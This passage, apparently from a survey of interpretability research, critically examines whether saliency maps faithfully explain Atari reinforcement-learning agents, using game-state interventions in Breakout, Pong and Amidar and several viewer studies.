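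The third problem is that viewers' expectations shape what they see. People learn games by sorting what they see into objects and causes, and researchers tend to assume that bright regions follow the same divisions. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* describes two Breakout agents with built-in attention layers. One agent's map lit up at the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and the paper takes this as a sign that the agent sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. The other agent's map lit up near the top of the screen after several upper bricks had gone, and the paper suggests that this agent has no concept of a tunnel and merely strikes where it has struck before. This simpler explanation would also fit the first map.

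### A template for claims

To make claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form:

concept set X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

For the Breakout tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. The arrow marks an inference, not a logical consequence, because the bricks could be salient for other reasons. The inference is testable because the network's weights are fixed after training, so if the agent has learned R, the link between R and the map should also hold on new screens that arrange the same concepts differently.

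A claim that fills in the template needs more detail before it can be tested. "The bricks are salient" needs a chosen output, a measure and something to compare the bricks with. R must rule something out, and B must be countable.

It also helps to write down which maps to expect if a rival explanation is true. Suppose a certain map has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true. If it is just as likely under the rival, seeing it doesn't help you choose between them. If it has a 10% chance under the rival, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim over the rival by nine.

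### The Pong kill shot

The Pong agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching the games, the researchers at first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, which highlighted the agent's own paddle but not the ball as the ball approached, then centred entirely on the ball after the shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploits a predictable game, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

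In the template, their reading might become:

- **X:** during the ten decisions before the ball arrives, the agent's paddle is salient in the policy map, while the ball and the opponent are not.
- **R:** the agent has learned a fixed series of paddle positions that leads to the winning shot.
- **B:** the agent follows this series whatever the ball and the opponent do, and usually loses the point if either departs from its normal course.

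At least four other explanations fit the same map:

| Explanation | Why the paddle is bright and the ball dark | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | The agent needs to know only how far it has got in the routine | The agent still meets the ball after a small change to its course in mid-flight |
| Memory | The agent stored the ball's course from earlier screens | Hiding the ball throughout its approach leaves the agent's moves unchanged |
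| Shared change | Blurring the paddle shifts all the logits together, which doesn't affect the choice | The paddle also outshines the ball in a map of the chosen action's log-probability |
| Weak blur | The blurred ball keeps the same centre, so the network can still locate it | Moving the ball on the current screen changes the logits no more than blurring it does |
| Unusual screens | The researchers noticed a striking but rare pattern | The paddle outshines the ball in nearly every approach across many new games |

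The shared-change and unusual-screens explanations are the easiest to check, because they require only new maps of ordinary play. The weak-blur explanation is less likely than the others, since maps made with the same blur did highlight the ball after the shot. The memory explanation has some support from the test in which Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory.

Predictability also doesn't explain why the ball is dark before the shot and bright after it, since the ball is equally predictable at both times. Greydanus and colleagues point out that neither paddle can affect the outcome once the shot has been hit. That would explain why the paddles go dark, but not why the ball brightens.

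Recordings of ordinary play can provide another early check. If the routine is fixed, the paddle should follow nearly the same path before each kill shot. Widely varying paths would count against a fixed routine, but similar paths would not prove one, because similar balls call for similar paths. The joystick actions may still differ if the agent samples its moves. With a 95% chance of choosing the planned action at each of 20 decisions, the agent would complete the series as planned only 36% of the time. It would therefore need to see its own paddle to correct its slips, and this is consistent with the map.

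Overfitting to the opponent is a separate claim. An agent that follows a fixed routine might hit a shot too steep for any opponent with the same paddle speed to return, and an agent that tracks the ball closely might still exploit a weakness of this particular opponent. Testing for overfitting requires playing the agent against a different opponent.

### Why agreement with human gaze is not enough

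*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* compared its attention maps with eye-tracking recordings of people playing five Atari games, which might seem a more objective way to interpret maps. It reports that the maps matched human gaze better than chance, though a few of its scores are at or below chance level, and that no network design was clearly best.

Its results also show that designs can perform similarly even when their maps differ greatly in how well they match where people looked. Two designs averaged 601 and 624 points in Breakout. At the places people looked, the first design's map was 1.34 standard deviations above its own average, and the second's was only 0.51 above.

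In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared PPO agents with a network that predicts human gaze. They used blur-based maps for six games and left out gradient maps, partly because these may highlight regions with no relevant objects. They were therefore already choosing a method partly by how sensible its maps look.

The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it, so more than half of the final correlation was there before the agents had learned anything about the game. One likely reason is that objects stand out from a plain background for both people and random filters. During training, the similarity to gaze also correlated with the game score, at about 0.81. But both increase as training goes on, so this doesn't show that the maps are faithful or that human-like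 attention causes better play.

A faithful map may have to differ from human gaze. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9999, which gives distant rewards almost full weight, the Breakout agent's map centred on the number of remaining lives. People rarely look there because they can remember how many lives they have left. If the agent's output depends on that display, a map closer to human gaze would be less faithful.

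Because people can remember things without looking at them again, Guo and colleagues also used a measure meant to penalise a map only for missing what people look at. It still penalises extra saliency indirectly, because each map's values add up to 1. If half the saliency falls on the lives display, only half is left for everything else, which worsens the measure by ln 2, or about 0.69.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like just before the agent lost a life than at other times. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent noticed the right objects but chose the wrong action. That interpretation assumes that the maps are faithful. Alternatively, a nearby enemy may draw both human gaze and saliency to the same small area. Guo and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from unusual maps and then testing them by changing the game.

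### What viewers learn from maps

Whether saliency maps help people understand an agent is a separate question from whether the maps are faithful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the first question with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice. One group saw no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars that split the predicted reward by source, and the fourth saw both maps and bars. The researchers made the maps by changing objects' properties, such as turning a friend into an enemy, rather than by using gradients.

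At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave p = 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

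Maps may have helped participants notice that the agent behaved differently when close to death, since 10 of the 15 who noticed had seen maps. But if half of all participants saw maps, 10 or more of those 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

No explanation consistently improved participants' predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, apparently because there was too much information to take in. The researchers had also told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to interpret saliency as gaze.

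*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether LRP maps help people understand Pac-Man agents. Participants watched short clips, with or without maps, that showed either typical moments or moments selected as important from the agent's Q-values. They then compared the agents' performance and described the agents' strategies. Seeing important moments significantly improved their answers on both tasks. Adding maps made no significant difference in most cases, though some evidence suggested that maps helped people identify what information an agent relied on.

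Other studies found benefits in narrower tasks. In the student survey by Greydanus and colleagues, maps helped people spot an agent that relied on a planted cue. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people could match object saliency maps to clips of Pac-Man. But people could also do this with a map that only outlined the objects, so their success doesn't show that they understood the agent. The study also asked people to predict Pac-Man's next move, and Huber and colleagues report that maps gave no clear advantage on that task.

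Several later viewer studies tested explanations other than saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced saliency maps with reward decomposition because of the weak results in Huber and colleagues' study. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people to test whether its explanations help people find the causes of an agent's mistakes. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to predict an Atari agent's actions from a simplified policy and to rate their trust in the agent, though the rating alone doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

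*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) uses a task with a known answer. Participants see altered Pac-Man screens and choose which of two agents should play on their behalf to reach a given goal. The researchers check the choice against the agents' results over 50 games. A study of gradient maps could use the same task and add a group that sees maps from a network with random weights. If that group chose as well as the group that saw the trained agents' maps, any benefit from the maps would not come from information about what the agents had learned.

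## Testing the claim by changing the game

A researcher can test whether a Breakout agent aims at tunnels by moving the tunnel. This game-state intervention produces a new saliency map and new behaviour, and the researcher should predict both before looking at either.

### From a claim to an experiment

A claim in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend names the objects that should be salient, what the agent has learned and how it behaves as a result. For the tunnel, the experiment could run like this:

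```
for each saved game with a nearly finished tunnel:
    for change in [nothing, move the tunnel, control change]:
        go back 3 decisions and make the change
        replay the recorded actions       # refills the frame stack
        record the saliency on the tunnel
        let the agent play on, several times
        record how often the ball goes into the tunnel
compare each change with "nothing"
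```

The researcher needs to go back three decisions because the network receives four screens at once. If the bricks moved only on the newest screen, the four screens would show the wall jumping sideways, which never happens in play. The moved bricks can deflect the ball during the replay, and the researcher should leave those cases out.

The control change should alter about as many pixels as the main change, but it should affect a feature that shouldn't matter if the claim is true, such as the shade of the side walls. If both changes disrupt the agent's play equally, the experiment has shown only that the agent plays badly on unfamiliar screens.

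The map and the behaviour need separate predictions because they can come apart:

| Saliency on the moved tunnel | Ball sent to the moved tunnel | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Yes | The agent aims at tunnels |
| Stays high | No | The output responds to the tunnel, but the agent doesn't aim at it |
| Falls | Yes | The agent aims at tunnels and the map misses it |
| Falls | No | The agent learned something tied to the old position |

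### Changing the state instead of the pixels

The state of the game determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's output, and the output determines the action. Blurring or covering part of a screen changes the pixels directly and might produce an image the game would never draw. If the state is changed instead, the game still draws the screen by its own rules. A state change also affects later play, because moved bricks deflect the ball and earn points, whereas a blurred brick is back to normal on the next screen.

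Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels without altering the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept under test. For example, a tunnel in Breakout is still a tunnel when the screen is mirrored. A "fat-hand" change alters the concept too, as when moving the player to another part of a maze also changes its distance from every enemy. Testing a claim about tunnels in general requires a semantics-preserving change.

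Even changing the game's state can produce a screen the agent has never seen. For example, Breakout can draw a wall with thirty missing bricks and a score of zero, but no player could reach that state.

Atrey and colleagues worked with ToyBox, the reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the state directly. Other tools work on the original games, whose state is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory. OCAtari identifies which bytes hold each object's position, colour or visibility and uses them to list what is on the screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites these bytes and offers 50 variations of 16 games. In Freeway, setting bytes 77 to 86 to zero turns every car black, and giving bytes 33 to 43 the same value makes all the cars drive at the same speed. Some overwrites have no effect, so the result is worth checking on the screen. In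 Pong, two bytes hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game ignores and then replaces any new value in byte 50, so only byte 21 moves the paddle.

To see how agents cope, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the normal games and tested them on variants. They also trained agents on the variants themselves and had people play both versions. These are four of the nine variants in their comparison:

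| Variant | PPO, normal game | Same agents, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, normal game | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

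The PPO agents' average score fell in all nine variants, so one should expect a change to lower the score whether or not the claim being tested is true. A lower score supports the claim only if a comparable control change reduces the score less.

The agents trained on a variant show whether an agent can still learn to play it. In Kangaroo, these agents also scored zero. Agents in the normal game tend to collect points by punching monkeys, and the agents trained without monkeys never found the way to the top of the level. Their score of zero has nothing to do with what they see, which is a reason to count the behaviour named in the claim as well as the points.

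### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues added a cue of their own to three games. "Hint pixels" at the top of each screen marked the action that an expert agent rated best. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints on the screen, and trained a control set the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. In all three games, blur-based saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents trained with real hints.

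The result is good evidence that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent from the agent's play. But the hint is an easy case because it stays in one place and gives the answer on its own.

The test also doesn't show how much the agents depended on the hints. On some screens the maps were bright on both the hints and the ball, and Greydanus and colleagues report no games in which they removed the hints or made them point to a wrong action. An agent that simply obeys the hint would make a mistake when the hint is wrong, while one that also tracks the ball might not.

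A test that works with saliency maps made by blurring won't necessarily work with gradient maps. Anyone repeating it with gradient maps should take the gradient of the difference between two logits rather than of the log-probability, because the log-probability levels off when a reliable hint makes the agent almost certain.

Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. One agent had useful hints, and the other was a control. The students first watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps.

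| | Agent with useful hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the saliency maps, 18 students correctly chose the control agent, up from 11. When asked what the other agent mainly used, 67.7% said the ball after watching the plain video, and the same percentage said the hint pixels after seeing the maps. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The maps probably account for most of it, because students who changed their minds generally mentioned "the green dots" that marked the hints.

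### The tunnel that moved

Nobody added the tunnel to Breakout as a test, so testing the claim has to start from a trained agent and a guess about what it has learned. Atrey and colleagues trained an A2C agent for 40 million steps and took a screen on which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel. They mirrored the wall alone, then the wall together with the ball and paddle, and also shifted the bricks sideways by different distances. They reasoned that if the agent recognised tunnels as such, the bright area should move with the tunnel and keep roughly the same intensity.

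The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, the researchers also tried moving it and the ball to the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that the tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position, and that the popular claim does not hold for all tunnels.

One objection is that a network need not treat mirrored screens alike. The standard network's convolutional layers use the same filters everywhere, but a filter that responds to the left edge of a gap need not respond to the right edge. The layers' strides multiply to 8, so shifting the bricks by, say, 3 pixels changes the pattern of activity rather than just moving it. The layer of 512 units then has separate weights for each cell of the 7 by 7 grid. An agent that has always dug on one side may therefore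 have learned the value of a hole there but nothing about holes elsewhere.

Suppose the state value includes the term 2L, where L measures how open a tunnel at the left edge is, but has no term for a tunnel at the right edge. The derivative of the value with respect to the tunnel's openness is then 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Moving the tunnel from left to right makes its saliency disappear, and the map is correct in both cases. The claim that the agent values tunnels in general is false, because it values only a tunnel at the left edge.

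The experiment is therefore evidence against the human interpretation, but not necessarily against the map. Testing the map would also require closing the tunnel in each position and measuring how much the output changes. If closing the tunnel on the right changed the output just as much, its low saliency there would be an error. Atrey and colleagues also don't report where the agent sent the ball after the change, so the behaviour in the claim remains untested. Their appendix gives plain-gradient results for two studies of Amidar, but not for the tunnel.

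### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player fills in a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They formed the hypothesis that the agent used the score as a guide, perhaps by associating each score with the next move of a memorised route. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
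- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They averaged 50 runs of each version over the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward in all four versions, usually because it died early, though the size of the loss varied. The saliency of the score over time stayed close to that in the normal game.

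They then measured, step by step, whether larger losses of reward went with larger changes in saliency. The correlations were between 0.041 and 0.274 for maps made by removing objects, and between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur-based maps. For plain gradients, they were 0.281 with the random score, 0.286 with the fixed one and 0.261 with the falling one. The highest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

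The paper's text describes the object-removal correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats each of the 1,000 steps as an independent data point. Successive steps of a game are not independent, so the evidence for any correlation is weaker than the p-values indicate. After an early death, the researchers also carried the last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, which may have affected the correlations.

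Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency doesn't determine the behaviour. This is fair, but the experiment also supports the maps in one respect. The maps marked the score as important, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. However, the maps didn't show which changes would do the most harm.

A gradient map could hardly have shown that. In the three-input version of Pong, each logit contains the term 2s, where s is the brightness of the score. The derivative with respect to s is 2 whether s is 0 or 1, so a faithful gradient map stays the same when the score changes, even though the logits change.

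### Moving the enemies

Enemies near the player often looked brighter on the Amidar maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. To test this, Atrey and colleagues first compared each of five enemies' distance from the player with its saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are more salient.

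| Map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object removal | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Plain gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

The first range excludes one enemy's correlation of −0.298, which is probably a misprint, since its p-value of 0.35 would fit −0.030.

In ordinary play, the blur and gradient maps correlate weakly with distance, although Atrey and colleagues report no correlation. All ten correlations have the predicted sign and nine have p-values below 0.05, but distance accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the blur-based maps and at most 2% in the gradient maps.

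Moving the enemies is a better test because, in ordinary play, a close enemy may coincide with something else that raises saliency, such as a particular corner of the grid. After the change, only one of the ten correlations for object-removal and blur-based maps had a p-value near 0.01. With ten tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

The table lists correlations of 0 with p-values of 0 for the plain gradient, but a correlation of exactly zero has a p-value of 1. The calculation probably failed, perhaps because the measured saliency never varied. The paper treats these zeros as strong evidence that distance has no effect, but they are not reliable evidence about gradients and distance.

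The results refute the proposed link between saliency and distance from enemies, but they don't show how well the agent avoids enemies. The study did not measure this, and an agent could do it well without its saliency maps becoming brighter as enemies approach.

### New colours for the bricks

Atrey and colleagues studied one kind of agent, which they chose arbitrarily because they were mainly interested in the method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared four training algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents for each. DQN agents and agents trained with QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of one average, both had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

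If these figures reflect what the agents depend on, changing the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. The study gave the bricks new colours, left their positions alone and measured the relative change in score over ten games:

Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score

An agent that drops from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN agents, Δr approached −1 during training, while for A2C and PPO agents it stayed near 0. In a control test, recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

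The control makes the result much more convincing because it rules out a general difficulty with new colours. Still, the four training methods form only two groups, which differ in many ways besides their saliency. The study therefore also varied, within a single method, the number of past game situations that the agent keeps in memory to learn from. With 100 or 1,000 stored situations, the bricks' share of saliency in DQN agents was close to that in A2C and PPO agents. With 100,000 or a million, it was far higher, up to about 60%. The DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, although all the DQN agents scored similarly in the normal game. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

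The networks receive greyscale screens, so a new colour reaches them as a different shade of grey. The test shows that the DQN agents depended on the shade of the bricks. It doesn't show that the PPO agents ignored the bricks, because a network could respond to the layout of the wall across a range of shades.

### A choice between two balls

The study used its own version of Pong to test whether saliency also predicts what an agent does when it has to choose. The basic variant has one ball. Another adds a second ball that earns nothing. In a third, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses. The two balls start out moving in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so the agent cannot go for both at first.

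After training, 20 agents per version faced 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, which was the first ball when the second earned nothing and the second ball when hitting it earned points. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes went for it. The overall pattern was the same in new agents trained with the balls' colours swapped.

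The saliency profiles of the two versions with two balls barely overlapped. Their separation, measured with 50 agents of each kind, was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The study attributes this separation to the rewards, but the balls also moved differently. The worthless ball bounced off both paddles, whereas the rewarding second ball passed through the opponent's. A cleaner comparison would change the reward but not the motion.

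The rewards could also explain why saliency agrees with behaviour, since anyone who knows the rules would guess which ball an agent prefers. The agents' remaining interest in the worthless ball is more informative, because knowing the rules is not enough to predict it.

### The same findings with gradients

The maps behind these results came from layer-wise relevance propagation. In a repeat with five agents per training method, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method also showed that DQN and QR-DQN agents preferred the bricks. In the two-ball games, with 50 agents per version, these three methods also put more saliency on the ball that agents went for, though relevance propagation separated the balls more clearly. The three methods put more saliency on the agent's displayed score, but that saliency may come from a paddle near the top of the screen.

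The games with recoloured bricks and the trials with two balls do not depend on any map, so they also test the gradient maps. Their results are the best evidence so far that plain gradients can pick out something that matters to Atari agents, but they apply only to the gradient of the last hidden layer, not to the gradient of an action's score.

It also concerns averages over many agents and 50 screens. Knowing that DQN agents as a group depend on the bricks doesn't explain why one agent moved left at a certain moment. To find out, the researcher would have to change the bricks in that saved game and see whether the agent still moves left.

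Another limit is that someone has to decide in advance which objects to list, and according to the study, distances and speeds are hard to label this way. If an agent responds to the gap between the ball and its paddle, the profile will show it as responding to the ball and the paddle.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose their actions with a decision tree, a series of readable yes-or-no questions about objects and the distances between them. In ordinary Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%.

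The researchers suspected ordinary networks had found the same shortcut. They tested PPO agents with the usual convolutional network in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but still plays. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents did similarly badly. Yet saliency maps of these agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which made their play look sensible. Delfosse and colleagues say this casts serious doubt on how faithful and detailed such maps are.

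The doubt about the maps' detail is better founded than the doubt about their faithfulness. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. But it was wrong to assume that the agents used the paddle only to aim past the opponent. A map of pixels does not show what would happen if the ball and the opponent's paddle were at different heights, which almost never happens in normal play.

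Suppose an agent steers its paddle towards the height 0.1b + 0.9o, where b is the height of the ball and o is the height of the opponent's paddle. When both are at 0.6, the agent goes to 0.6 and meets the ball. If the opponent's paddle stops at 0.2 while the ball is still at 0.6, the agent goes to 0.24 and misses. The derivatives with respect to b and o are 0.1 and 0.9, which would have shown that the agent relies mainly on the opponent's paddle. But a saliency map gives derivatives with respect to pixels, and the ball and paddle differ in size and shape, so their brightness on the map doesn't reveal these weights.

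Making the opponent invisible also creates a screen unlike any in training, which alone could disrupt a network. The "lazy enemy" version of Pong in HackAtari is a better test because the screen looks normal. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit the ball back, so its position is misleading while the ball is coming towards the agent.

| Players | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy |
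|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on normal Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO trained on the lazy enemy | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents went from winning easily at normal Pong to losing badly on the lazy version, though they still did better than random play. Agents trained on the lazy version did well, so the change does not make the game harder to learn. People were much worse than the agents at normal Pong, but the change didn't make them play worse.

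An agent with a memorised routine might also fail here, because a lazy opponent may return the ball from unusual positions. A researcher could separate the two explanations by moving only the opponent's paddle in saved games, then only the ball, and recording where the agent's paddle goes each time. An agent that uses the shortcut should follow the opponent's paddle.

The same shortcut was available in the two-ball game, because the programmed opponent always moves to the height of the first ball. Agents may have reached that ball by copying the opponent, and the trials can't rule this out because they show only which ball the agents went to.

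### What a rebuilt console makes known

Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console so that gradients pass from the joystick to the pixels, and they give an example of a badly misleading gradient. The joystick moves the cannon in Space Invaders, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero at every pixel, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a very small push on the joystick doesn't change it. When they replaced the jump between positions with a smooth transition, the gradient for "right" fell entirely on the cannon. They could tell which result was correct because they knew how the console works.

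An agent has no such answer key, and Maier and colleagues state that they do not study a learned agent or rank saliency methods.

The console could still help to ask better questions of an agent's network. If h is the height of the ball, the chain rule gives the response of an output y to moving the ball:

∂y/∂h = Σₚ (∂y/∂xₚ) · (∂xₚ/∂h)

The first factor is the plain gradient at pixel p. The second is the change in that pixel's brightness as the ball moves, which a smooth version of the console could supply. The result would give one number for the ball and another for the opponent's paddle, in the same units, which the Pong maps did not. A researcher can get a similar number from an ordinary emulator, without gradients, by moving the ball one pixel in the console's memory, redrawing the frame stack and running the network again.
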